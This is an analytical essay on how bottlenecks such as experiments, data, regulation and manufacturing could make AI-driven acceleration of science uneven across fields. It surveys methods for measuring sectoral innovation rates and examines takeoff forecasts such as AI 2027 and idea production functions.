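# How Bottlenecks in Particular Sectors Could Limit AI-Driven Technological Acceleration

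## Why AI might speed up technology, and why unevenly

AI-driven technological acceleration is the hypothesis that AI systems able to do the work of human researchers would make science and technology advance many times faster than they have so far. Until recently, people did nearly all the thinking that research needs, and the world trains new researchers slowly. Computers that could do the same thinking would remove that limit, and other limits, called bottlenecks, would then matter more. A bottleneck is an input or step whose scarcity holds back the result even when other inputs are plentiful. A laboratory with a thousand chemists and one working spectrometer can get results only as fast as the spectrometer can analyze samples. Bottlenecks differ between fields, so even people who expect a very large speed-up expect it to be uneven.

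### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this pace, they imagine every discovery, invention and new idea from 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925, with each interval a tenth as long. In this version of history, Neil Armstrong walks on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

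The forecast applies the same exercise to the future. It predicts that all the progress one would expect by 2125, if technology kept to the pace of the last hundred years, will arrive within ten. "A century" here means the amount of progress that would take a hundred years at the past rate.

The forecast is based on growth in research effort, which is the total useful work that people and AI put into research, measured in equivalent human researchers. The human part grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the AI part could grow about 25-fold a year, because companies were installing more chips and getting more useful work out of each one. While AI contributes little, its growth barely affects the total. Once it contributes as much as people do, total effort starts to grow at close to AI's rate. They calculate that this would be more than enough to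 produce the forecast speed-up, even after allowing for duplicated work and for the easier discoveries running out.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything in the replay sped up together, history would take the same course and finish sooner. But they worry that people would still think, sleep and hold elections at the old speed. They compare this to a twentieth century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Some technologies would also speed up more than others.

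### Why some fields would move faster than others

In pure mathematics, the problem, the attempted solutions and the decisive check can all be on a computer, as DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory notes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. Each failed attempt can inform the next immediately, without waiting for a delivery, a cell culture or time on a shared instrument. Computing time still costs money, but there are few other constraints. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR (2026) detected a speed-up by August 2026 in mathematical discovery and in the finding of software vulnerabilities, but not yet in the public record of improvements to algorithms.

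Particle physics is near the opposite extreme. Testing a new theory may take a machine on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider. In the Google DeepMind paper *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) observe that such machines take years to build and that everyone with an idea competes for time on them. They also treat drug development as a hard case. An AI system might propose a promising molecule in an afternoon, but the laboratory tests and staged human trials that follow can last a decade. Materials science is a mixed case. Computers can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists must still make a crystal to find out whether it behaves as predicted.

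Tomašev and colleagues conclude that the acceleration could be "highly jagged", with faster progress in fields where a computer can check the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the fields in the same order, so people who expect a technology explosion and people mainly worried about laboratory budgets agree on this ranking.

Even within a single project, AI would speed up some tasks more than others. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) starts from optimistic scenarios in the literature, which imply that thinking tasks, such as interpreting results, could reach at most about 100 times their present speed, and physical tasks about 25 times. The researchers then asked respondents how far those figures overstate what is plausible.

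### What holds intelligence back

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described the limits more generally in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay he published on his own site in October 2024. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The system has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. Amodei rejects both the idea that such a system would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

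To get at the ground in between, he borrows from economics. Economists ask what one more worker or one more machine would add to production, given everything else in place. Amodei asks the same of intelligence. The marginal returns to intelligence are how much faster a field advances when the intelligence applied to it rises and other inputs stay the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring pilots, and he lists five things that could leave intelligence in the position of those pilots:

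- Speed of the outside world. Cells and animals live at a fixed pace, hardware takes time to build, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
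- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so an enormous increase in computing power buys only a slightly longer forecast.
- Constraints from humans. Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments behave as they do. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, and in Amodei's view regulation or misplaced fear has kept them from mattering more.
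- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

In his account, only the physical laws are absolute. The other limits constrain progress strongly at first, but intelligence then "increasingly routes around" them. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals. Better science might make trials in people smaller or less necessary, and governments might reform the rules. This is plausible, but the workarounds also take time. For example, someone has to build the bigger accelerator, and researchers have to compare a simulation with an experiment before the simulation can replace it. DeBardeleben expects good measurements to become more valuable as simulations multiply, because they show where the simulations can be trusted.

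For biology, Amodei guesses that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that a very few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things. The same researchers often make several of them, sometimes on neglected side projects, and many could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that a shortage of talent held back such discoveries. This inference is reasonable but weakly supported, because it relies on one former biologist's memory of successes and leaves out clever people who spent years on tools that never worked. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments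 take a minimum amount of time and researchers need several rounds of them, even if they run many in parallel.

### Substitutes and complements

How much these limits matter depends on how far cheap thinking can replace whatever stays scarce. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with coal and gas in power generation. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like planes and pilots. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. If experiments become 1 per cent more expensive relative to thinking, an elasticity of 0.5 means researchers cut their ratio of experiments to thinking by 0.5 per cent, while an elasticity of 2 means they cut it by 2 per cent.

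The dividing line is one, and a small example shows why. Suppose that progress depends on thinking, T, and experiments, E, and that one unit of each yields one unit of progress. A standard formula in economics gives progress as

Y = (½T^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where σ is the elasticity. Now hold experiments at one unit and let AI multiply the thinking.

| Units of thinking | Progress if elasticity is 0.5 | Progress if elasticity is 2 |
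|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, more thinking alone can never more than double progress, because experiments become the bottleneck. At 100 units of thinking, a second unit of experiments would increase progress far more than another 9,900 units of thinking. With an elasticity of 2, more thinking keeps increasing progress without limit. In real research, the elasticity may change over time. Amodei's point about working around limits amounts to a claim that the elasticity is low in the first year or two and rises as people find new methods.

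### Discovery, technology and output

"Faster progress" can mean three things. The first is faster discovery, such as researchers proving theorems or finding the causes of diseases sooner. The second is faster development, in which engineers and firms turn knowledge into technology that works reliably and can be manufactured. The third is faster growth in economic output, the goods and services a country produces, which depends on how many people adopt the technology and how much of the economy it affects.

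Economists usually track technological progress through total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's output grows by 5 per cent in a year when its labour and capital together grow by 3 per cent, TFP has risen by about 2 per cent. TFP reflects technology only once it is in use, so a new proof adds almost nothing until someone builds something with it, and the same is true of a new drug until it gets through trials and makes patients more productive.

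The gaps between the three can be long. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei separates discovering a drug from manufacturing it, getting it past regulators and delivering it to everyone. He says that getting COVID vaccines to the public took a year and a half, and that polio persists in remote places half a century after a vaccine became available. He also says the economy might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year with powerful AI. That is several times the world's present growth rate of roughly 3 per cent, but a smaller increase than the tenfold or greater one he expects in biology. In his essay, he explains that he is less confident in AI's effect on the economy than in its power to invent, because human constraints limit the economy more.

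Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly divides the path of a technology into invention, innovation (the making of products) and diffusion in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, his project with Sayash Kapoor. Each stage has its own measurements and speed limits. Benchmarks track invention, whereas the last part of diffusion shows up only in economic statistics. AI itself illustrates the gap, since according to the slides about 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI when it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. A research boom would require diffusion twice, because laboratories must first adopt AI and everyone else must then adopt what the laboratories produce.

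### Where the two sides part

Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known critics of the idea of a sudden transformation. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, spread over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that impacts will be gradual even if capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI systems and better system design cannot remove them. By that reasoning, a burst of AI-made theorems is not evidence against their view. They discuss the prediction of a century of progress in a decade in a separate essay, *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Judging by its title, they seem far from accepting that prediction.

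MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and manual work would slow research, but still think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could account for all of it even if medicine and particle physics did not advance. They also expect abundant AI reasoning to change how laboratories work. It would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing and analysing the best experiments. AI could reanalyse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations, while people, and later robots, ran many more experiments at once.

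The averaging argument is weaker than it seems. A decade with three centuries' worth of progress in mathematics and none in medicine might average out to a century of progress, but it would do little for patients. Tomašev and colleagues are more cautious about simulations and old data. Records of past patients reveal correlations but cannot by themselves establish causes. Simulations are often crude, and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws. Some of the external limits that critics cite are also weaker than others. DeBardeleben grants that capable AI would make it easier to choose experiments and check results, since both involve reasoning. The remaining limits would be measurements that nobody has made and decisions for which an institution must be accountable.

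Some of the remaining bottlenecks depend on policy. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European regulatory pipelines, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). Amodei fears that without reform, a surge of new candidates will overwhelm the system, but he thinks relatively simple changes would help considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor also want institutions to change, but they expect this to be slow and uncertain. They cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the disadvantages of keeping it are clear.

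## Measuring how fast each sector has innovated

A forecast of a century's progress in a decade depends on knowing how much progress a field normally makes in a year. Good measurements exist for transistors, solar panels and corn, but they are poor or missing for much of medicine and construction. Researchers have measured progress using performance trends, experience curves, productivity statistics, counts of milestones, expert judgement and records of sudden jumps. These methods often disagree about the same field, and none alone shows how much research effort the progress took.

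### Performance trends

The most direct method follows one measure of performance over many years, such as the number of transistors on a chip. If performance rises from P₀ to P_T in T years, the annual rate of improvement is

k = ln(P_T/P₀)/T

and performance doubles every ln 2/k years. A k of 0.1 means growth of about 10.5 per cent a year, and a k of 0.363 means about 44 per cent. The best-known case is Moore's law, Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name for any technology that improves at a steady exponential rate.

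*Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains performance data for 30 technologies. For each technology, Triulzi and Magee kept only the record-breaking values and fitted a straight line to their logarithms over time. The slope of that line is k. The table combines some of these rates with two other series. One is the 41 years of solar module prices used in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). The other, which stands in for construction, is the costs of building wind farms collected in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026).

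| Sector | Measure | Data | k per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (scanners) | MRI resolution per second and dollar | 1980–2006 | 0.475 | 1.5 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Chips | Transistors per processor | 1972–2006 | 0.363 | 1.9 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Solar | Module watts per dollar | 41 years | 0.121 | 5.7 years | Lafond and colleagues |
| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 | 0.070 | 10 years | Triulzi and Magee |
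| Engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 | 0.057 | 12 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Machine tools | Milling power divided by error | 1939–2012 | 0.034 | 20 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Crops | Hybrid corn yield per acre | 1996–2015 | 0.012 | 58 years | Triulzi and Magee |
| Construction | Wind farm cost per kilowatt, without the turbine | Almost 30 years | About 0 | None | Baumgärtner and Farmer |

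Even excluding construction, the fastest rate is about 40 times the slowest. Several of the series end well before the present, so they are more useful as a baseline from before the AI boom than as a guide to current speed. Where a record was long enough, Triulzi and Magee fitted the line only to the years after 1976.

How fast a sector appears to innovate depends heavily on the measure chosen. Batteries stored about 7 per cent more energy per kilogram each year, but their price fell by more than 90 per cent in a decade, according to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20% every time global capacity*. The fall in price gives a k of at least 0.23, more than three times the rate for energy per kilogram. Both rates are useful, since a carmaker may care most about price and an aircraft designer about weight.

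Innovation in medicine is harder to measure because a scanner that takes sharper pictures faster and for less money does not necessarily make patients healthier. Anuraag Singh, quoted in MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, says that researchers have rarely, if ever, measured long-run performance in clinical medicine or software.

Some technologies have no improvement to extrapolate. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found no long-term trend in the inflation-adjusted price of coal over 150 years. American nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive over the decades the paper examined.

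### Predicting rates from patents

Because long performance records are scarce, Christopher Magee, Giorgio Triulzi and Singh estimate the missing rates from patents. Patents form a network by citing earlier patents. A patent is central to this network if many chains of citations linking older inventions to newer ones pass through it. Triulzi and Magee calculated the centrality of 5.26 million American patents. They compared each score with scores from 1,000 randomised networks, and then with those of other patents filed in the same year. For each technology, they averaged the centrality of the patents that its patents cite. Technologies that build on central inventions tend to improve faster, so they used this average to predict k, the technology's rate of improvement.

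In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), the three researchers extended the method to 1,757 domains, which are groups of inventions that serve the same function and rely on the same science. MIT News reports that the predicted rates range from 2 per cent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 216 per cent, for systems that exchange information over several channels. More than 80 per cent of the domains improve by less than 25 per cent a year. The domains that improve faster than chips are mostly based on software and algorithms.

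An earlier version of the prediction method explained about three-quarters of the variation in rates among 28 technologies, according to *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017). In Triulzi and Magee's data, the predicted rate is within a factor of two of the measured rate for 21 of the 30 technologies. It is nearly exact for memory chips, but less than half the measured rate for genome sequencing and four times the measured rate for corn. At the predicted rate, corn yields would double in 14 years instead of 58.

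The predictions are therefore good enough to sort fast fields from slow ones, but too rough to give any single field a reliable baseline. The highest predictions deserve particular caution because they are far above the fastest rate researchers have measured, a k of 0.65 for optical telecommunications.

### Experience curves

A performance trend relates progress to time, whereas an experience curve relates it to production. In a 1936 study of aeroplanes, Theodore Wright found that unit cost fell by a constant share each time cumulative output, the total number ever built, doubled. Wright's law can be written as

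cost = a × Z^(−b)

where Z is cumulative output and a is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of Z cuts the cost by a share of 1 − 2^(−b). To estimate b, researchers need a record of costs and a record of production. They often have only prices, and they usually have to guess how much producers had made before the record began.

An experience curve can fit the data well even if production did not cause the improvement. Lafond and colleagues fitted experience curves to 51 products, including milk. Over 78 years, dairy performance improved by about 2 per cent a year while cumulative output grew by 0.7 per cent a year. Taken literally, the fitted curve means that doubling cumulative milk output would make dairying six times as efficient. Better breeding and feed are more likely causes than the quantity of milk produced. Causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a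 product when it gets cheaper.

### Solar power calculated both ways

Whether time or production better predicts prices matters a great deal for an AI research boom. In the solar series of Lafond and colleagues, the logarithm of the price fell by 0.121 a year, while the logarithm of cumulative output rose by 0.318 a year. Dividing 0.121 by 0.318 gives a b of 0.38, which means the price fell by 23 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output.

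On the calendar trend, a tenfold price cut takes ln 10/0.121, or 19 years. If research drives the trend and AI makes research ten times as fast, the cut takes about two years. On the experience curve, a tenfold cut requires cumulative output to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.38), or about 430. At the historical growth rate of output this also takes 19 years, so we cannot tell from past data which law is right. If the experience curve is right, faster research would not shorten the 19 years unless factories also grew faster. To finish in two years, manufacturers would have to make more than 400 times as many panels as they had made in all of history.

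Other published figures for solar lead to quite different results. If the price falls 20 per cent with each doubling of output, the figure Our World in Data quotes, a tenfold price cut requires about a 1,300-fold rise in output. Human Progress reports an industry estimate of 26 per cent, which would require only a 200-fold rise.

The endpoints of Our World in Data's *Solar PV module prices vs. cumulative capacity* imply that prices fell 24 per cent with each doubling of installed capacity, rather than 20 per cent. The price fell from $106.09 a watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, or nearly 21 doublings. A 20 per cent fall per doubling would have brought the price down only to about $1. Prices also move for reasons unrelated to technology. Human Progress attributes the steep falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition.

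Research, production experience and building on a larger scale probably all help to lower costs. Pratama, Gidden and colleagues (2025), in *Learning, economies of scale, and knowledge gap effects on power generation technology*, found that separating scale from learning explains past costs better. They warn that a simple experience curve may underestimate how quickly new technologies get cheaper. AI might therefore help to cut costs by designing larger plants before the industry has much experience with them, although companies would still have to build them.

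An average for a whole technology can also hide a bottleneck in one part of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that since 1990 the cost of solar modules and the other costs of a solar installation have both fallen by about 12 per cent a year. Wind turbines have become only about 4 per cent cheaper each year, and the remaining costs of a wind farm have not fallen. A plausible reason is that manufacturers made wind power cheaper by building larger turbines, which are harder to install. If these trends continue, solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while wind will approach a floor of about $35 no matter how cheap the turbines become.

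### Testing the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond tested calendar trends on 53 technologies by pretending to be in the past. They estimated each trend from the data available at some earlier date, forecast the years that followed and compared the forecasts with what happened. In their basic model, the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. The variance of the forecast error is then

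K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The τ inside the brackets reflects future shocks, and τ²/m reflects error in the estimated trend. With a K of 0.153 for solar and 40 yearly changes, the standard error of a ten-year forecast is 0.54 in logarithms. The price could thus easily turn out 1.7 times higher or lower than predicted. Farmer and Lafond conclude that trends do sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasting becomes useless.

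In a comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues, Moore's law and Wright's law roughly tied for first place. Lafond and colleagues compared the two on 51 technologies and found Wright's law only slightly more accurate, even though they gave it actual future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't know. Output usually grows at a fairly steady exponential rate, so time and cumulative production rise together and their effects are hard to separate in the data.

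Recent work has not settled whether production or time better predicts how costs fall. Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their predictions of how national costs differ from the global average, but considered two global series too short for a meaningful test of the laws themselves. They cite research on production in the Second World War, which found that extra demand lowered prices but that a simple time trend predicted them about as well. Wright's law predicts that solar will cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under plausible rates of construction, while the time trend predicts $8. The forecasts diverge because solar construction cannot keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind together would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

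Predicting prices from an experience curve also requires a forecast of production. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (2026) offers one method, based on the S-shaped curves along which 120 mature technologies spread. Its central forecasts are typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. For solar, a factor-of-two error in cumulative output would change the predicted price by roughly a quarter.

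In nearly all the data behind these tests, production grew as time passed. An AI boom could make research much faster while factories expanded at their old pace, and past forecasts provide little evidence about which law would hold in that case.

### Productivity by industry

Official productivity statistics cover whole industries, including those with no obvious measure of performance. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates TFP for each major industry, counting energy, materials and purchased services as inputs alongside labour and capital. TFP rose in only 12 of 21 major industries between 2019 and 2024, according to the Bureau's *Total factor productivity increased in 12 out of 21 major industries* (2026).

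Figures for a single year are very noisy. Retail trade and agriculture led the gains in total factor productivity (TFP) in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). But in another year, covered by the Bureau's *Total factor productivity, combined inputs, and output percent change in major industries*, TFP fell by 6.5 per cent on farms, 5.1 per cent in construction and 14.2 per cent in oil and gas extraction. TFP in oil and gas fell because inputs grew by 24.2 per cent and output by only 6.6 per cent, not because companies had become worse at drilling. They may have been paying for wells that did not yet produce much.

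Averaging over many years removes most of this noise, but other problems remain. Statisticians have to convert better quality into a larger quantity of output, which is much easier for corn than for surgery with fewer complications. Research can also lower TFP at first, since it uses labour and equipment years before there is anything to sell.

### Counting milestones

If a sector has no good measure of performance, researchers can count events such as new drugs or solved problems. They make a dated list, using a rule for what belongs on it, and calculate the average number per year. Mathematics suits this method well because mathematicians often agree in advance on which problems matter and can usually tell when someone has solved one.

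In most fields, the milestones on a list are far from equal. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the future of AI, found that penicillin did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths more than ten years ahead of trend, even though it would come near the top of any list of medical milestones. Larger counts also do not reliably mean faster progress. For example, MIT News reported that the number of patents in a domain was a poor guide to how fast it improved.

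Small counts also vary by chance. If a field averages four breakthroughs a decade and they arrive at random, about one decade in twenty will have eight or more, even if the pace of research hasn't changed. A count can also stay steady while the cost of each breakthrough rises. Each new drug, for example, has tended to take more research spending than the last.

### Asking experts

In *AI Progress Estimate*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to measure progress without performance data. He asked AI researchers with 20 years' experience how far their subfield had come in that time, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. His own answer was 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years (20/0.10 to 20/0.05).

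Hanson surveyed about 15 experts. Most put progress in their subfields at less than 10 per cent, and only one had seen acceleration, according to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from their answers to a wait of 372 years for human-level AI, compared with 36 years using all responses to a larger 2016 survey and 142 years using a subset of them.

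The method asks people about a past they experienced, but it also asks them to judge the distance to a point that nobody has reached. Small disagreements about that distance have large effects, and changing an estimate from 10 to 5 per cent adds 200 years. The assumption of a constant rate has also held up poorly. Natural language processing was one of the subfields in Hanson's survey, and AI systems can now write and converse at a level that his extrapolation put centuries away.

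Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. They still recommend using expert opinion alongside statistical forecasts.

### Sudden jumps

An average rate can hide abrupt changes. AI Impacts looked for such changes in 38 measures of technology and expressed each jump as the number of years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, equaled 351 years of progress in the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean. The first transatlantic telegraph cable equaled 2,085 years of progress in the speed of messages. AI Impacts found ten events that produced a robust jump of more than 100 years in at least one measure, and 53 that produced smaller or less certain jumps.

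Twenty of the 38 measures had at least one jump of more than ten years of progress. This probably exaggerates how common jumps are, because the researchers mainly chose cases where they expected to find them. Jumps were also concentrated in measures of a single product feature, such as speed or size. Large jumps occurred in 11 of these 16 measures, but in none of the 6 that were proxies for a product's overall performance. Nuclear weapons, for example, represented about 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight, but they were not clearly a more cost-effective explosive.

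Some jumps were followed by a permanently faster trend. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts rose by 0.41 degrees a year until the discovery of a new compound in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward. A forecast based on the average of the two periods would have been too high before 1987 and too low afterward.

Whether a jump appears can depend on the trend one assumes. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest sailing warships made 11 jumps of ten years or more between 1637 and 1876 when compared with a linear or exponential trend, but none when compared with a hyperbolic trend, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

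## From a historical rate to compressed progress in months

The simplest way to forecast a burst of faster research is to multiply. A progress multiplier is how many times faster a field advances than it did at its historical rate. Equivalent years are an amount of progress stated as the years it would have taken at that rate. Then

equivalent years = progress multiplier × time elapsed

A field that moves ten times faster than usual for six months makes five years' worth of its usual progress. In batteries, where the energy stored per kilogram used to rise by about 7 per cent a year, that would mean roughly 40 per cent more energy per kilogram.

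AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a real example of a large multiplier. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that laboratories would have needed 80 years of experiments to match one year of AlphaFold's output. But the multiplier of 80 applies only to the number of protein structures. AlphaFold does not supply all the details that experiments reveal, including some that matter for how drugs work, and drug development did not advance by 80 years in that time.

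AlphaFold's multiplier could be worked out afterwards. A forecaster has to guess the multiplier in advance, and also how long it will last.

### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long AI would take to go from outperforming the best human programmers to far outperforming people at every cognitive task. They considered only research on AI software and assumed that the computing power for training stayed fixed.

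They divided the stretch into three steps. For each step, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI, and how many times faster the work would go with the AI systems available at the start and end of the step.

| Step | Human-only years (median) | Progress multiplier | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | 5 rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
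| From superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| From superintelligent AI researcher to general superintelligence | 95 | 250 rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

At a constant multiplier of 25, 19 years of work would take nine months. At 250 it would take four weeks. The answer lies between the two because the multiplier rises as the work proceeds. If it rises exponentially with the share of the step completed, then

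time = (H/M₁) × (1 − M₁/M₂)/ln(M₂/M₁)

where H is the number of human-only years and M₁ and M₂ are the multipliers at the start and end. For the 19-year step this gives 0.30 years, and for the 95-year step 0.16 years, matching the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland got from their simulation. Together, 114 years of human research fit into about five and a half months.

The division is simple, so the forecast's accuracy depends on its inputs. The 19-year figure starts from a guess that it would take ten years of human AI research, at the 2025 pace, for AI to match a typical researcher at a leading company. Matching the best researcher would take another five. By definition, the next gap is twice as large on a logarithmic scale. Going from 10 to 15 years multiplies the total work by 1.5, so a gap twice as large multiplies it by 1.5², to about 34 years. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves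 19.

This method allows for diminishing returns, since each equal gain in ability takes more work than the one before. It is also extremely sensitive to the five-year guess. If the guess is ten years, the answer rises from 19 years to 60. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought anything from one to 25 years was plausible, which gives an 80 per cent range of 2.3 to 380 years for the step. For the 95-year step, the range is 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. At the same multipliers, a million years of human research would take about 1,700 years.

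They estimated the multiplier of 25 in three ways. One method multiplied guesses about separate improvements, such as better-chosen experiments, and gave 417, which they rejected as too high. The other two gave 26 and 24. To get 26, they started with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no extra computers. Informal polls suggested that the computing shortage would cut the gain to about sevenfold. They then multiplied by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, and reduced the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots.

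To get 24, the forecasters started from a survey of five current or former employees of AI companies. The agreement between 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight of the forecasters' acquaintances who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, the forecast's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, with an 80 per cent range from June 2027 to some time after 2100. Three professional forecasters whom Kokotajlo and Lifland consulted expected the 19-year step to take about a year instead of four months. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note saying the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

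The same month, they and their colleagues replaced it with a new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its median takeoff is slower, but it still gives a 38 per cent chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, if AI improves only at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland estimated a 30 per cent chance of getting from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year and a 60 per cent chance within three years.

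The AI Futures Project also found a mistake in a companion model that predicted when superhuman coders would arrive. The model implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, but faster research also uses up the easier improvements sooner. Correcting this, and lowering the estimate of how much early AI systems would help, delayed the predicted arrival by about two years.

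Equivalent years have a further problem at very large multipliers. A multiplier of 100 means that AI does in a year what people would have done in a century. But unaided people might never make some discoveries, just as chimpanzees would never discover what people have. Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the multiplier for such discoveries is infinite, and they do not know how to average it with the multipliers for other discoveries.

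### The idea production function

Economists have a more systematic way to allow for diminishing returns. An idea production function is an equation that links the speed of progress to research effort and to the progress already made. A common version is

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and α is a constant that sets the scale. For a whole economy, A is usually TFP, and for a single field it can be a measure of performance such as transistors per chip.

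The exponent λ (lambda) describes the "stepping on toes" effect, in which some of the gain from adding researchers at the same time is lost because they duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1, there is no loss, and doubling effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.75, doubling effort multiplies growth by only 1.68, and 100 times the effort produces about 32 times the growth.

The exponent β (beta) describes fishing out, in which further progress takes more research as the easier discoveries are used up. If β is 2.4, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate from a given research effort to less than a fifth. If λ is 0.75, restoring the old growth rate would then take about nine times as much research effort.

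In this equation, growth stays constant only if research effort rises fast enough to offset fishing out. The steady growth rate is

g = λ × (growth rate of research effort)/β

With λ at 0.75, β at 2.4 and effort growing by 4 per cent a year, g is 1.25 per cent a year. If effort instead stayed constant, growth would keep slowing from that rate, and a hundred years would produce only about 46 equivalent years of progress. Equivalent years therefore measure progress against a past in which the number of researchers kept growing.

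### How much harder ideas have become to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the main evidence for fishing out. It estimates research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, then compares this effort with the growth it produced. If growth stays the same while effort rises tenfold, each unit of effort has become a tenth as productive.

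They found this pattern in every field they examined. Doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In corn, one measure of research effort rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields grew no faster. In medicine, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, but the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled. Across the American economy, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1930 to 2015 without any lasting acceleration in TFP. From these figures, they estimated a β of 3.1 if λ is 1, or 2.4 if λ is 0.75.

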